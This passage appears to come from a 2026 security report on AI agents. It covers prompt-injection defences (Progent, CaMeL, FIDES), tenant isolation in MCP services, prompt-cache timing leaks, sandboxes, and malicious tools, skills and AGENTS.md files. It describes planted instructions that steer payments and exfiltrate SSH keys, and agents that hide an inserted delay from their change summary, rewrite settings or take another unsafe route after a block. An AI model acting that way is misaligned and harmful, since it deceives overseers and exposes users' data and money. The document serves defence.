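*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls the task needs. Two travel attacks only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, so Shi and colleagues removed them from the test. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the right tools.

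### CaMeL: a program written from the trusted request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL in March 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a form of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison had suggested two years earlier. In this pattern, one model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL expresses its plans in a restricted form of Python and labels data by where it came from. For the invoice assistant, this would work roughly as follows:

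1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and writes a short program that fetches the week's emails, finds the supplier, account and sum in each one, and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each result in a variable and records its origin.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model extracts it. The hidden line may trick this model into returning the attacker's account number, but it can't add a step to the program.
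4. Before running `pay_invoice`, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against a policy. The account number came from an email, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

The attacker can influence a value but not the sequence of calls, and the value keeps its label throughout. Progent's rules don't have these labels, so they could list permitted accounts but couldn't distinguish an account number the clerk typed from the same number in an email.

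The design has drawbacks. Python lets variables change type while a program runs and lets errors redirect the program's flow, which makes it hard to prove where data can travel. *Operationalizing CaMeL* therefore recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that must end. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent, whereas Progent can be added from outside. A program written in advance also suits "pay this week's invoices" better than "do whatever the supplier's email asks", because the second task's steps are in the untrusted email.

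*Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: removing unneeded tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. It also reports a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. The paper gives this ranking second-hand and without rates, so it doesn't show whether CaMeL stops more attacks or completes more tasks than Progent.

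### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied an older computer security method to agents. The paper's system, FIDES, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of the two.

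FIDES uses the labels to enforce two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to make the call and the call's arguments both came entirely from trusted data. It may send information only to people listed as allowed readers of that information. Under the second policy alone, a planted instruction could still make the agent send a message, but the message couldn't carry data to anyone not allowed to read it.

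Since a model keeps no reliable record of which text led to which call, FIDES assumes that everything in its input did. If the model reads one untrusted email, every call it proposes afterwards is untrusted, and the agent can do little more than read. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model where possible:

1. A tool returns its result with labels on the individual fields. For an email, the date might be trusted and the body untrusted.
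2. FIDES compares each field's label with that of the conversation so far. It shows the model the fields that wouldn't lower the conversation's trust, and replaces each of the others with a variable name.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can, for example, forward an email it has never read.
4. If the job requires some understanding of the text, the model can send the variable to a quarantined model with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with its own label.
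5. Before each call, FIDES replaces the variable names with their values and checks the labels on the call and its arguments against the policy.

Some tasks depend on what the text says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer. An attacker who controls the email can still make the answer wrong, but a single bit cannot carry an instruction. A policy may therefore accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text.

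Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that shows every tool result to the model. The table gives the number of successful attacks, counted after they reviewed the cases by hand, and the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
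|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack even for the basic agent, so the variables in FIDES mainly help it complete tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. This is the paper's main comparison, but a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an agent that has no defence. On a simple average over the four environments, the undefended agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better and widened FIDES's lead over the basic agent to 16 points.

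The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an attack works, and the labels can't distinguish a helpful bill from a hostile one. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or read something it didn't need, which lowered the trust level of the whole conversation.

The zero in the attack column also depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to guess where attacks will arrive. FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak, because someone who can see which tools an agent calls may infer something about the secret data that led to those calls. A planted instruction can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, unless the policy requires the text itself to come from a trusted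 source.

### A policy for `pay_invoice`

A useful policy for the invoice assistant combines Progent's conditions on arguments with the origin labels of CaMeL and FIDES. In plain notation, rather than the syntax of any one product, it could read:

```
permit pay_invoice(recipient, amount) when
    token.tenant == session.tenant
    and recipient in approved_accounts(token.tenant)
    and amount <= 5000
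    and origin(recipient) in {clerk, accounting_records}
    and origin(amount) in {clerk, accounting_records}
otherwise refuse
```

The first condition compares the customer named in the signed token with the customer whose employee is signed in. Neither value comes from the model. This matters because, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), models sometimes get past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. The approved accounts come from North's supplier records, which only North's staff can edit.

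In the attack, the model follows the hidden line and proposes to pay £4,200 into the attacker's account. The tenant matches and the amount is below the limit. But the account isn't on North's list and its number came from an email, either of which is enough reason to refuse the payment.

The origin conditions matter more when the attacker is a dishonest supplier that North already pays. Suppose North owes this supplier £490, and the supplier hides a request for £4,900 in an email. The supplier's account is on the list and the sum is below the limit, so a rule without origin conditions would allow the payment. With those conditions, the enforcement point refuses the payment because the amount came from the email.

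A legitimate payment passes only if the host controls what the model reads. If the model reads the whole email and then types out the account number, the system has to treat that number as untrusted and refuse the payment, even if the number is correct. FIDES instead keeps the email's body in a variable. The model calls `read_invoice`, which returns the supplier's account and the £4,200 from North's accounting records. It then passes both to `pay_invoice`, and the payment goes through because every condition holds. If the supplier has changed banks, the rule blocks payment to the new account until someone at North updates the records, which is a reasonable delay.

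When Progent blocks a tool call, its default error message tells the model to try other tools or arguments, which helps an agent doing legitimate work to recover. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that a model can also find another unsafe route after a check blocks the direct one. If the assistant can't pay the attacker, it might email them North's bank details instead, so `send_email` needs its own policy.

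### Roles, attributes and capabilities

The policy draws on three older ways of deciding who may do what. Role-based access control gives permissions to a job title. For example, everyone in North's accounts department may pay invoices, and so may the assistant when it works for them. Administrators find roles easy to manage, but the same permission applies to every payment.

Attribute-based access control checks facts about the request, such as the amount, the tenant, the time and the origin of the data. Most of the `pay_invoice` rule is attribute-based. These checks work only if the facts come from a reliable source. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model supplies an attribute, such as the purpose of a payment, the check depends on the model it is supposed to control.

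Capability-based access control, which Hardy favoured for his compiler, ties each permission to a particular object. The assistant could receive a capability to pay one supplier for one invoice, and could give a sub-agent a narrower one. A capability for the whole email service would be much too broad. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining roles for general entitlements, attributes for the individual call and capabilities for delegation.

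### Where the check can sit

A developer also has to decide where to put the enforcement point. Surapani and colleagues compare six places, which differ in the information available there and in their weaknesses.

| Place | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Misses calls that take another path |
| In the orchestrator, the program that runs the agent loop | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Covers only its own framework |
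| In a wrapper around each tool | Exact arguments | Misses the tool's hidden side effects |
| At a gateway in front of the tool servers | Token, operation and object | May lack the task and the origin of the data |
| At the operating-system boundary | Files, processes and network connections | Cannot relate an action to the user's purpose |
| In the service itself | Credential and requested operation | Often has no information about who is behind the credential |

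A check close to the bank is harder for a call to bypass than one close to the model, but it has little information about the task.

In the invoice attack, an orchestrator that tracks where each value came from can refuse the payment because the account number came from an email. A wrapper around `pay_invoice` can compare the recipient with the approved list, but it can't distinguish the clerk's £490 from the dishonest supplier's £4,900. A gateway can apply the same list and also read the tenant from the token. The operating system can detect only a permitted connection to the bank, and the bank receives a valid token and a well-formed order.

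If a sub-agent has its own copy of the bank credential and calls the bank directly, the request bypasses the orchestrator, the wrapper and the gateway. Only the bank can then refuse it, unless the operating system blocks the sub-agent from connecting to the bank.

Progent can run as a library inside the agent or as a proxy outside it. The library can check calls to every tool but needs a few lines of new code. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, but it misses any built-in tool that doesn't go through MCP.

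Coding agents show why operating-system controls are still useful. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that a check on tool calls covers the request to run a script but not what the script does afterwards, which may include starting other programs. Operating-system controls can block those programs from reading a file or opening a connection. But they usually need rules written in advance, and they return obscure errors that confuse the agent. They also restrict which resources an agent can use, not what it uses them for, so an agent with permission to send mail can still put a secret in an ordinary-looking message.

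AWS recommends a gateway that checks every request before the tool runs. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. Rules can use both the data in the signed token and the tool's arguments, which would cover the tenant, recipient and amount in the `pay_invoice` policy. A company can first run its rules in a mode that only logs decisions, to see which legitimate calls they would block.

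The gateway would still need the orchestrator to supply the origin of each argument. None of the six places has both full information about the job and control over every route to the service, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers of checks. For North, the orchestrator would track origins and refuse payments based on emails, and the gateway would check the tenant, the account and the limit. The bank would keep its own rules for any call that reached it by another route.

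## From June 2025: keeping one customer's data from another's agent

The `pay_invoice` policy checks that the tenant in the token matches the signed-in employee's tenant. This check protects only that tool. The invoice service also stores documents, search indexes, notes and temporary files for both firms, and South's data could reach North through any of them.

Tenant isolation means that one tenant can't read, change or infer another tenant's data, deliberately or by accident. A strict test is whether North's agent would get the same answers, at the same speed, if South were not a customer. Isolation has to hold against hostile customers too, because an attacker can often sign up as a tenant.

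A bug can leak one tenant's data to another without any attacker. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server in May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one customer's information to other customers' users. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. An agent that receives leaked data may copy it into a summary or an email, where it remains after the developer fixes the bug.

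### Why the platform must supply the tenant

Suppose the developer of the invoice service wrote one tool for all customers and let the model specify which customer it was working for:

```
read_invoice(tenant, invoice_id)
```

A clerk at North asks the assistant to explain a supplier's email. A hidden line in the email says that the relevant invoice is number 2203, filed under South. The model proposes this call:

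```
read_invoice(tenant="south", invoice_id=2203)
```

The server confirms that North's token is genuine, was issued for this server, and includes the `invoices:read` scope. It then looks up invoice 2203 under the tenant named in the call and returns South's invoice. The server is a confused deputy because its database login can read both firms' records and it let North's agent choose between them. The model could also make this call by mistake, without any planted instruction.

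The repair is to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments:

1. The model proposes `read_invoice(invoice_id=2203)`.
2. The server validates the token and reads the tenant from it, which is `north`.
3. The server's own code searches for a record with tenant `north` and number 2203.
4. It finds none and returns "not found".

If the model adds `tenant="south"` anyway, the server should reject the call and log it. The error for an invoice that belongs to South should be the same as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, North's agent could count South's invoices by trying one number after another. Long random invoice numbers make guessing harder, but they don't replace the check, because a number can turn up in a forwarded email or a log.

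When the assistant schedules a background job, the platform should record which tenant the job belongs to, in a field the model can't edit. The program that later runs the job should then request a token that works only for that tenant.

Some people work for several tenants, such as an outside accountant who keeps the books of both North and South. If the accountant's agent switched from South to North in mid-conversation, South's figures would still be in the model's context when it wrote to North. No database check would catch the leak, because each query would have been legitimate. A safer design puts the switch in the application's menu and starts a new conversation with a new token and an empty context.

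### Sessions and tokens

A server can't attach the right tenant to a request if it doesn't know who sent it. In *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*, the security company Trend Micro reports finding 492 MCP servers on the network with neither client authentication nor encryption. The number of exposed servers then almost tripled within a few months, according to the company's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*.

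Developers often build a server for one person and put that person's key in its settings. If they later open the server to many users, a request that arrives without a token may run with the original key. A September 2026 vulnerability entry for *mcp-atlassian*, a server that connects agents to Atlassian's software, is titled "Unauthenticated Global Credential Fallback". A server with several tenants should have no default credential and refuse any request that doesn't carry its own credential.

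Another failure appears only when requests overlap, if the program stores the current tenant in a variable that all requests share. North's request sets it to `north` and waits for the database. South's request then arrives and sets it to `south`. When North's request resumes, it reads South's records. A developer who tests with one user at a time will never see this. To prevent it, the program has to store the tenant separately for each request.

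Even a server that identifies every caller correctly can expose its tenants if an attacker reaches the tokens it handles. This happened in autumn 2026 at Mittwald, a German hosting company whose customers are mostly web agencies. Customers manage their websites in a control panel called mStudio, and Mittwald's MCP server let their AI assistants use the panel for them. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, gives this timeline from the company's own report:

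- On 21 October, the attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server.
- From 23 October, the attacker used the platform like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple injection attacks.
- On 27 October, the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.
- On 4 November, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off.

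The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token identifies a user who has already logged in, so a thief can use it without the password or a second factor. Each token granted all of that customer's rights in mStudio, including their access to projects. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects and revoked all the tokens.

An agency's login may cover the websites of many client businesses, so a single stolen token could expose firms that had never used the MCP server. *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by Cyberdine Systems, another hosting company, reports signs that someone retrieved files, databases or mailboxes from some projects. Mittwald is telling the affected customers individually whether this happened to them.

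Mittwald hasn't explained the flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, says it is unclear whether the fault lay in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. Mittwald's managing director believes the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. An ordinary script can be just as fast, and Martin notes that the company offered no other evidence.

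Attackers struck again on the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and shut down mStudio and remote logins as a precaution. It said it had found no unauthorised access to its internal systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reported that the company restored mStudio and remote logins around midday on 13 November and the website that afternoon, but that the MCP server was still off and Mittwald had not published the detailed account it had promised for that week.

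Without knowing the flaw, nobody outside Mittwald can say which check would have stopped the theft. How much each token can access is a separate problem with a known remedy. Cornelißen advises customers of similar services to find out whether they can limit a token to individual projects or to read-only access. If an agency's token had covered one project, stealing it would have exposed only that project. But an agent that manages all of an agency's websites would need many such tokens, and an attacker who could read every token on the server would still get them all.

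### Databases

Most services whose customers share a database keep every customer's records in the same tables, with a column that names the tenant. Each query must include a condition such as `tenant = 'north'`. If a programmer forgets the condition in even one query, that query exposes every customer's records.

Some databases can filter rows by tenant automatically, using a feature that PostgreSQL calls row-level security. The server sets the current tenant at the start of each transaction, and the database hides all other tenants' rows, even from a query that doesn't filter by tenant. This matters more for agents than for ordinary applications, because some tools let the model write its own queries, and no programmer reviews those before they run.

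Row-level security can fail in two well-known ways. Servers reuse database connections to save time, so a setting from South's request can carry over to North's unless the server limits it to a single transaction. The database also exempts administrators and, by default, the table's owner from these rules, so a developer who connects the agent's tools through the owner's account turns the protection off, probably without noticing.

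Attackers can also change the query itself. Akamai, a network and security company, used an automated tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers and found serious flaws in servers for three widely used database products. One was the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. It verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level and validated the query, but it didn't check the argument that named the database. It put that argument in front of the query text, and its validator examined only the first part of the combined text. Anyone with access to a connected client could put a complete command in the database name and run it. Apache released a patch in December 2025.

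When a service gives each customer a separate database, the database name identifies the tenant. The platform should therefore choose the name, for the same reason that it should supply `north` in the invoice example.

The server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted queries over the network without a login. It checked that each query began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, but such a query can still read another customer's table. StarTree, which maintains the server, added a login option in October 2025, but operators have to enable it. Akamai reports that the weak query check is still in the code.

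### Search indexes

An agent often searches for documents by meaning rather than by exact words. The service converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in an index. It converts the agent's question the same way and returns the passages with the closest vectors. If both firms' documents are in one index, the closest match to North's question about late deliveries may be a letter from South's files.

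The service can filter by tenant before or after the search. If it filters afterwards and seven of the ten closest passages belong to South, North's agent gets only three results, even if North has twenty useful documents slightly further down the list. South's passages have also passed through the program, where a log or a ranking step may have kept a copy. Filtering first avoids both problems, if the index supports it. A separate index for each tenant also works and removes the filter that someone could forget, but hundreds of small indexes take more work to run.

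A search index holds information from the original documents, so it needs the same access rules, and the service must remove a document's entries when it deletes the document. Developers may protect the documents but leave the index open. Akamai found that one part of Alibaba's MCP server for its database service let anyone who could reach it search a vector index without logging in. The index could contain table names and descriptions of how a customer's database is organised. Alibaba judged the report "not applicable" and left the code unchanged.

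### Agent memory and cached results

Many agents save notes between conversations, such as "the clerk prefers payments on Fridays". A service that stores notes by user name alone may mix up the notes of Anna at North and Anna at South. It should file each note under the tenant and the user, and take both from the token.

Shared memory can also carry instructions from one customer to another. Suppose the software company lets its assistant learn general lessons from all its customers. An attacker emails North a false claim that a delivery company has changed its bank account, and the assistant saves it as a lesson. The next time South pays that delivery company, South's agent retrieves the claim. None of South's data has leaked, but someone who can only write to North has influenced a payment at South. The simplest control is not to share memory between tenants. If the company wants shared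 lessons, a person should review each one before other customers' agents can read it.

Caches of tool results fail in a similar way. To save time, the service may keep the result of `read_invoice(1187)` and reuse it when the same call arrives again. But both firms may have an invoice 1187. If the cache key contains only the tool's name and arguments, South's agent gets North's invoice, because the second request never reaches the database and its filter. Removing the tenant from the tool's arguments, as recommended above, makes this mistake easier because the two firms' calls look identical. The cache key must therefore include the tenant. If the result depends on a person's permissions, the key must also include the user, or a junior employee could receive an answer prepared for the finance director.

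### What response times reveal

A cache inside the model's own software can leak information without returning anyone else's text. Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole prompt. Companies that run models save the intermediate results, and if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, they reuse the saved work and the answer starts sooner. Somebody who shares the cache can therefore test a guess about another customer's prompt:

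1. The attacker guesses how the other customer's prompt begins, for example with a request about a particular supplier.
2. The attacker sends a prompt with that beginning and measures the time until the first word arrives.
3. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how common such sharing was among 17 companies that sell access to models. They sent a long random prompt from one account, then sent a prompt with the same beginning from another and timed the reply. They compared these times with those for new random prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets of times should follow the same distribution, so a statistically significant difference is evidence of sharing. They detected caching at eight companies, seven of which shared the cache between customers. Several companies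 changed their systems after the researchers contacted them.

The study shows that the signal exists, but a real attacker has a harder task. The researchers knew what the first account had sent, whereas an attacker has to guess the text from the first word onward. That is feasible when there are few possibilities, such as which of 20 suppliers a company is asking about, but very hard for a free-form letter. Testing a guess also puts it into the cache, so a second measurement of the same guess is fast even if no one else ever sent it.

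A model company can stop leaks between its own customers by giving each one a separate cache. North and South would still share a cache, because the model company's only customer here is the software company that runs the invoice service. The software company has to separate its tenants itself, which it can do by adding a secret random string for each tenant to the prompt. South's guesses then never match North's text, because South doesn't know North's string.

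The position of the secret string determines how much text the model has to process. Suppose the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and 200 tenants each send one request while the cache is fresh. If the tenants share a cache without the string, the model processes those 5,000 tokens once. If the string comes at the beginning, no two tenants' prompts match, so the model processes them 200 times, a million tokens in total. If the string comes after the standing instructions and before any of the tenant's own text, the model can still reuse the 5,000 tokens, and an attacker learns only that somebody has used the service recently. The software company should put the string there unless the instructions differ between tenants and are confidential.

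### Code sandboxes

An agent may write and run a short program, for example to add up a spreadsheet. The service has to treat that program as hostile, because the model may have written it after reading a planted instruction. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections the program can use.

Many services use containers, which separate programs but share the operating system's kernel. The kernel is the core that controls the machine, and a flaw in it can let a program escape from North's container and read South's. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, is a stronger boundary because the program would also have to break through the virtualisation layer. MicroVMs use more memory than containers and usually take longer to start.

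Either kind can fail if it is run carelessly. If the service keeps a sandbox running after North's job and gives it to South, South's program may find North's spreadsheet in a temporary folder. The service should never reuse a sandbox for another tenant, and deleting it after every job is safer still. It should also block connections to other sandboxes and to the platform's internal services.

Credentials can also leak without any program escaping its sandbox. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps the user's real keys outside, where a proxy adds them to requests to approved services. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a researcher at the security company Endor Labs found that a changed third-party add-on could make the proxy send keys to a destination the user had never approved. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker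 released a fix on 30 November 2026. The researcher demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks. A company that uses sandboxes to separate tenants therefore also has to check which tenant's key the proxy adds to each request and where the proxy sends that key.

### The hosting provider's administrative credentials

All the boundaries so far depend on the company that runs the machines. Smithery lists MCP servers and hosts them for developers. A developer supplies a code repository, and Smithery builds it into a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. The `dockerBuildPath` setting in the repository specifies which folder Smithery builds from.

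Smithery didn't properly restrict that setting, as Ferry, in *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise*, explains for GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked secrets. This made possible a path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to leave the folder where a program should stay:

1. The attacker submits a repository whose build path points to a folder on Smithery's build machine, outside the repository.
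2. The build process reads files from that folder, and the attacker copies them out.
3. The files include an administrative credential with far more access than the build needs.
4. With that credential, the attacker can run code on other customers' servers and intercept the keys that their users send.

An attacker could have used the flaw to reach more than 3,000 hosted servers. Smithery fixed it quickly after GitGuardian reported it.

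Checking that the build path stays inside the repository would have stopped the first step. Least privilege would have limited the damage even without that check. A machine that builds one customer's image needs permission to store that image, but not to control running servers. The provider can also run each build in a fresh sandbox that contains no long-lived credentials.

Ordinary web hosting shows how much depends on this layer. Hosting companies use a program called cPanel to manage many customers' websites on one machine. According to Dr. Web's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke beim cPanel*, a flaw in cPanel gave attackers full control of a server without a password, and they exploited it from February 2026, about two months before a patch was available. One such server may hold dozens or hundreds of customers. A customer with strong passwords and up-to-date software could still lose everything,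 including the backups, which many hosts keep on the same machine.

### Shared systems or separate ones

A service can separate its tenants logically, with software rules on shared machines, or give each tenant its own database, encryption key or machine. These arrangements differ most in what happens when a programmer forgets to filter data by tenant.

| Arrangement | Result of a forgotten tenant filter | Main cost |
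|---|---|---|
| Shared tables, filtered by the application | The query returns every tenant's records | Every query needs a correct filter |
| Shared tables with row-level security | The database still hides other tenants' rows | Developers must set the tenant correctly on every transaction |
| A database and login for each tenant | The query can reach only one tenant's records | Hundreds of databases to update and back up |
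| An encryption key for each tenant | The query returns records that the program can't read without the other tenant's key | Key management, and difficulty searching encrypted text |
| Separate machines for each tenant | The other tenants' records are not on the machine | The highest price, with much capacity standing idle |

Sharing one system can save money, since 200 small customers rarely need 200 machines. It can also improve security, because a company can patch one shared system in an afternoon, while 200 separate ones may diverge over time until some lack an important fix. A small team will probably run one well-tested system better than hundreds of copies.

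The case for giving each customer a separate system is that programmers make mistakes, and in a shared system each mistake can affect more customers. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimise what users share, supports this. Separate systems also let a customer choose which country its data is stored in, and let the company shut down one compromised tenant while the others keep working.

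Giving each tenant a separate encryption key protects less than customers may expect. If the application can request any tenant's key, a bug that fetches South's record can fetch South's key as well. To prevent this, the key service has to check the tenant's token itself before it releases a key. Separate keys do protect data on stolen disks and backups, and the company can make a former customer's data unreadable by destroying one key.

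The choice can differ by layer. Row-level security is reasonable protection for invoices in a shared database. Code that the model writes is much less predictable, so each tenant's code should run in its own microVM. The bank credentials should have separate keys in a service that the model can't query, because a leak there costs money immediately.

A large customer such as a hospital may still pay for its own machines, but it should first ask who can administer them. At Smithery, a single credential gave access to thousands of customers' servers, and giving each server its own hardware would not have changed that. The hospital's machines also need their own administrative credentials, stored off any system that handles other customers' work.

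## From September 2025: malicious tools, skills and instruction files

In September 2025, researchers found an agent tool whose publisher was the attacker, so its users installed the malicious code themselves. In the Smithery case, an attacker would have had to break into servers that honest developers had written. Malicious software packages are an old problem, but agents read their dependencies as well as run them, and sometimes choose them.

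A tool's description goes into the model's context, where it can act like any other planted instruction. SoftwareSeni repeats an example from the security company CrowdStrike, in which the description of a tool called `add_numbers` contains an instruction to read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and pass it in an argument called `sidenote`. The agent adds the numbers correctly but also sends the key to the tool. A programmer reviewing the code would find only a function that adds numbers and accepts a note.

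A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. Legitimate skills often tell agents to install programs and run commands, so a malicious one doesn't look unusual. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that such a skill can direct an agent to use the files, command line and logged-in accounts the agent already has, without needing a conventional exploit.

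### postmark-mcp

Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, had an MCP server on GitHub but had not released it on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and published it there as `postmark-mcp`. Fifteen versions worked correctly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

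Koi, the security company that discovered the change, estimated that 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. These figures are guesses, because Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. Koi also warned of tools that work normally for months before a malicious update, but this one probably became malicious two days after its first upload. The Hacker News (2025) dates that upload to 15 September and counts 1,643 downloads in all, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September.

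Users trusted a name that seemed to belong to Postmark, and accepted an update because earlier versions had worked. Checking the model's tool calls would not have protected them. Progent, for example, would have seen only the supplier's address in a call to email a supplier and allowed it, because the server added the blind copy afterwards. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi asked about it, but copies already on users' machines kept working.

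### Skills on public registries

Attackers moved to skills as soon as registries for them appeared. On ClawHub, a registry for the agent OpenClaw, OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January 2026, and another 386 from the following days. Most posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency. Island, another security company, later found more than 800 GitHub repositories posing as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April. Public registries and catalogues had listed these repositories more than 600 times.

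The best-documented case is a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs it from archived pages and the attacker's public code. The attacker mainly targeted users of an AI tool called Paperclip.

1. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied Paperclip's source code, including its skills, into a GitHub account with a similar name.
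2. By 5 July, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the real ones. One already showed 2,264 installs.
3. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document to the skills. It said that the copied repository was the only supported way to install Paperclip, and included a command to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it.
4. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program looked for 127 files, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent whatever it found to the attacker.
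5. Zenity noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

The main skill files described ordinary work and told the agent to open the setup document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Honest developers also split their skills this way, to keep unneeded text out of the model's context. A person who read only the main file would have missed the command.

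The skills in this family showed 1.7 million installs in total, but nobody knows how many people they affected. The counter doesn't measure unique users, Zenity added up the figures for many related skills, and some installs happened before 11 July. After a skill was installed, the malware ran only if an agent followed the setup document or ran the attacker's altered copy of Paperclip.

The same attacker put a version of the credential-stealing program in two packages on PyPI, the public Python package library. Other researchers reported one in under two hours and the other within an hour. But the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on the registry's trending list. One likely reason is that package scanners have long looked for code that collects credentials, while these skills contained prose and a download command, and the program itself was on another server.

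### Instruction files

Coding agents also follow instructions in files that nobody installed as a dependency. Projects often contain a README, which explains how to set them up, and a rule file for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), instructions hidden in README files made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. NVIDIA also demonstrated an attack in which a compromised code library wrote its own `AGENTS.md`. The file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to insert a five-minute delay into programs and leave it out of its summary of the changes. OpenAI replied that this added little to the risk of using a compromised library.

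In October 2026, the security company Forever reported a case that needed no compromised library. Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package called `function-color`. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user clicking or giving permission. Operating systems show a prompt before running a downloaded program, but this was a text file. Forever doesn't know how the file reached the computer.

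Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. When Forever opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it followed the planted file in more than 90% of attempts. The 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), the agent also added a bogus tool server to its machine-wide settings, so later sessions in other folders loaded it too.

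Forever found Anthropic's Claude Code much harder to fool and wrote a different file for it. This file presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's requests and the user's login token to a server that Forever controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run code within the same session. All these rates come from Forever's own tests, and the two agents faced different attacks, since Codex read the real attacker's file, usually with a harmless program in place of the malware. The file on the customer's computer remains a single known case.

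Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous to the companies, which could stop a file in a project folder from changing settings for the whole machine, or require a person to approve the exact change. Claude Code normally asks for approval of such changes, which limits the attack but evidently doesn't stop it. Forever advises people never to start a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any instruction file written by someone else before letting an agent use it.

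### Servers that attack before the first tool call

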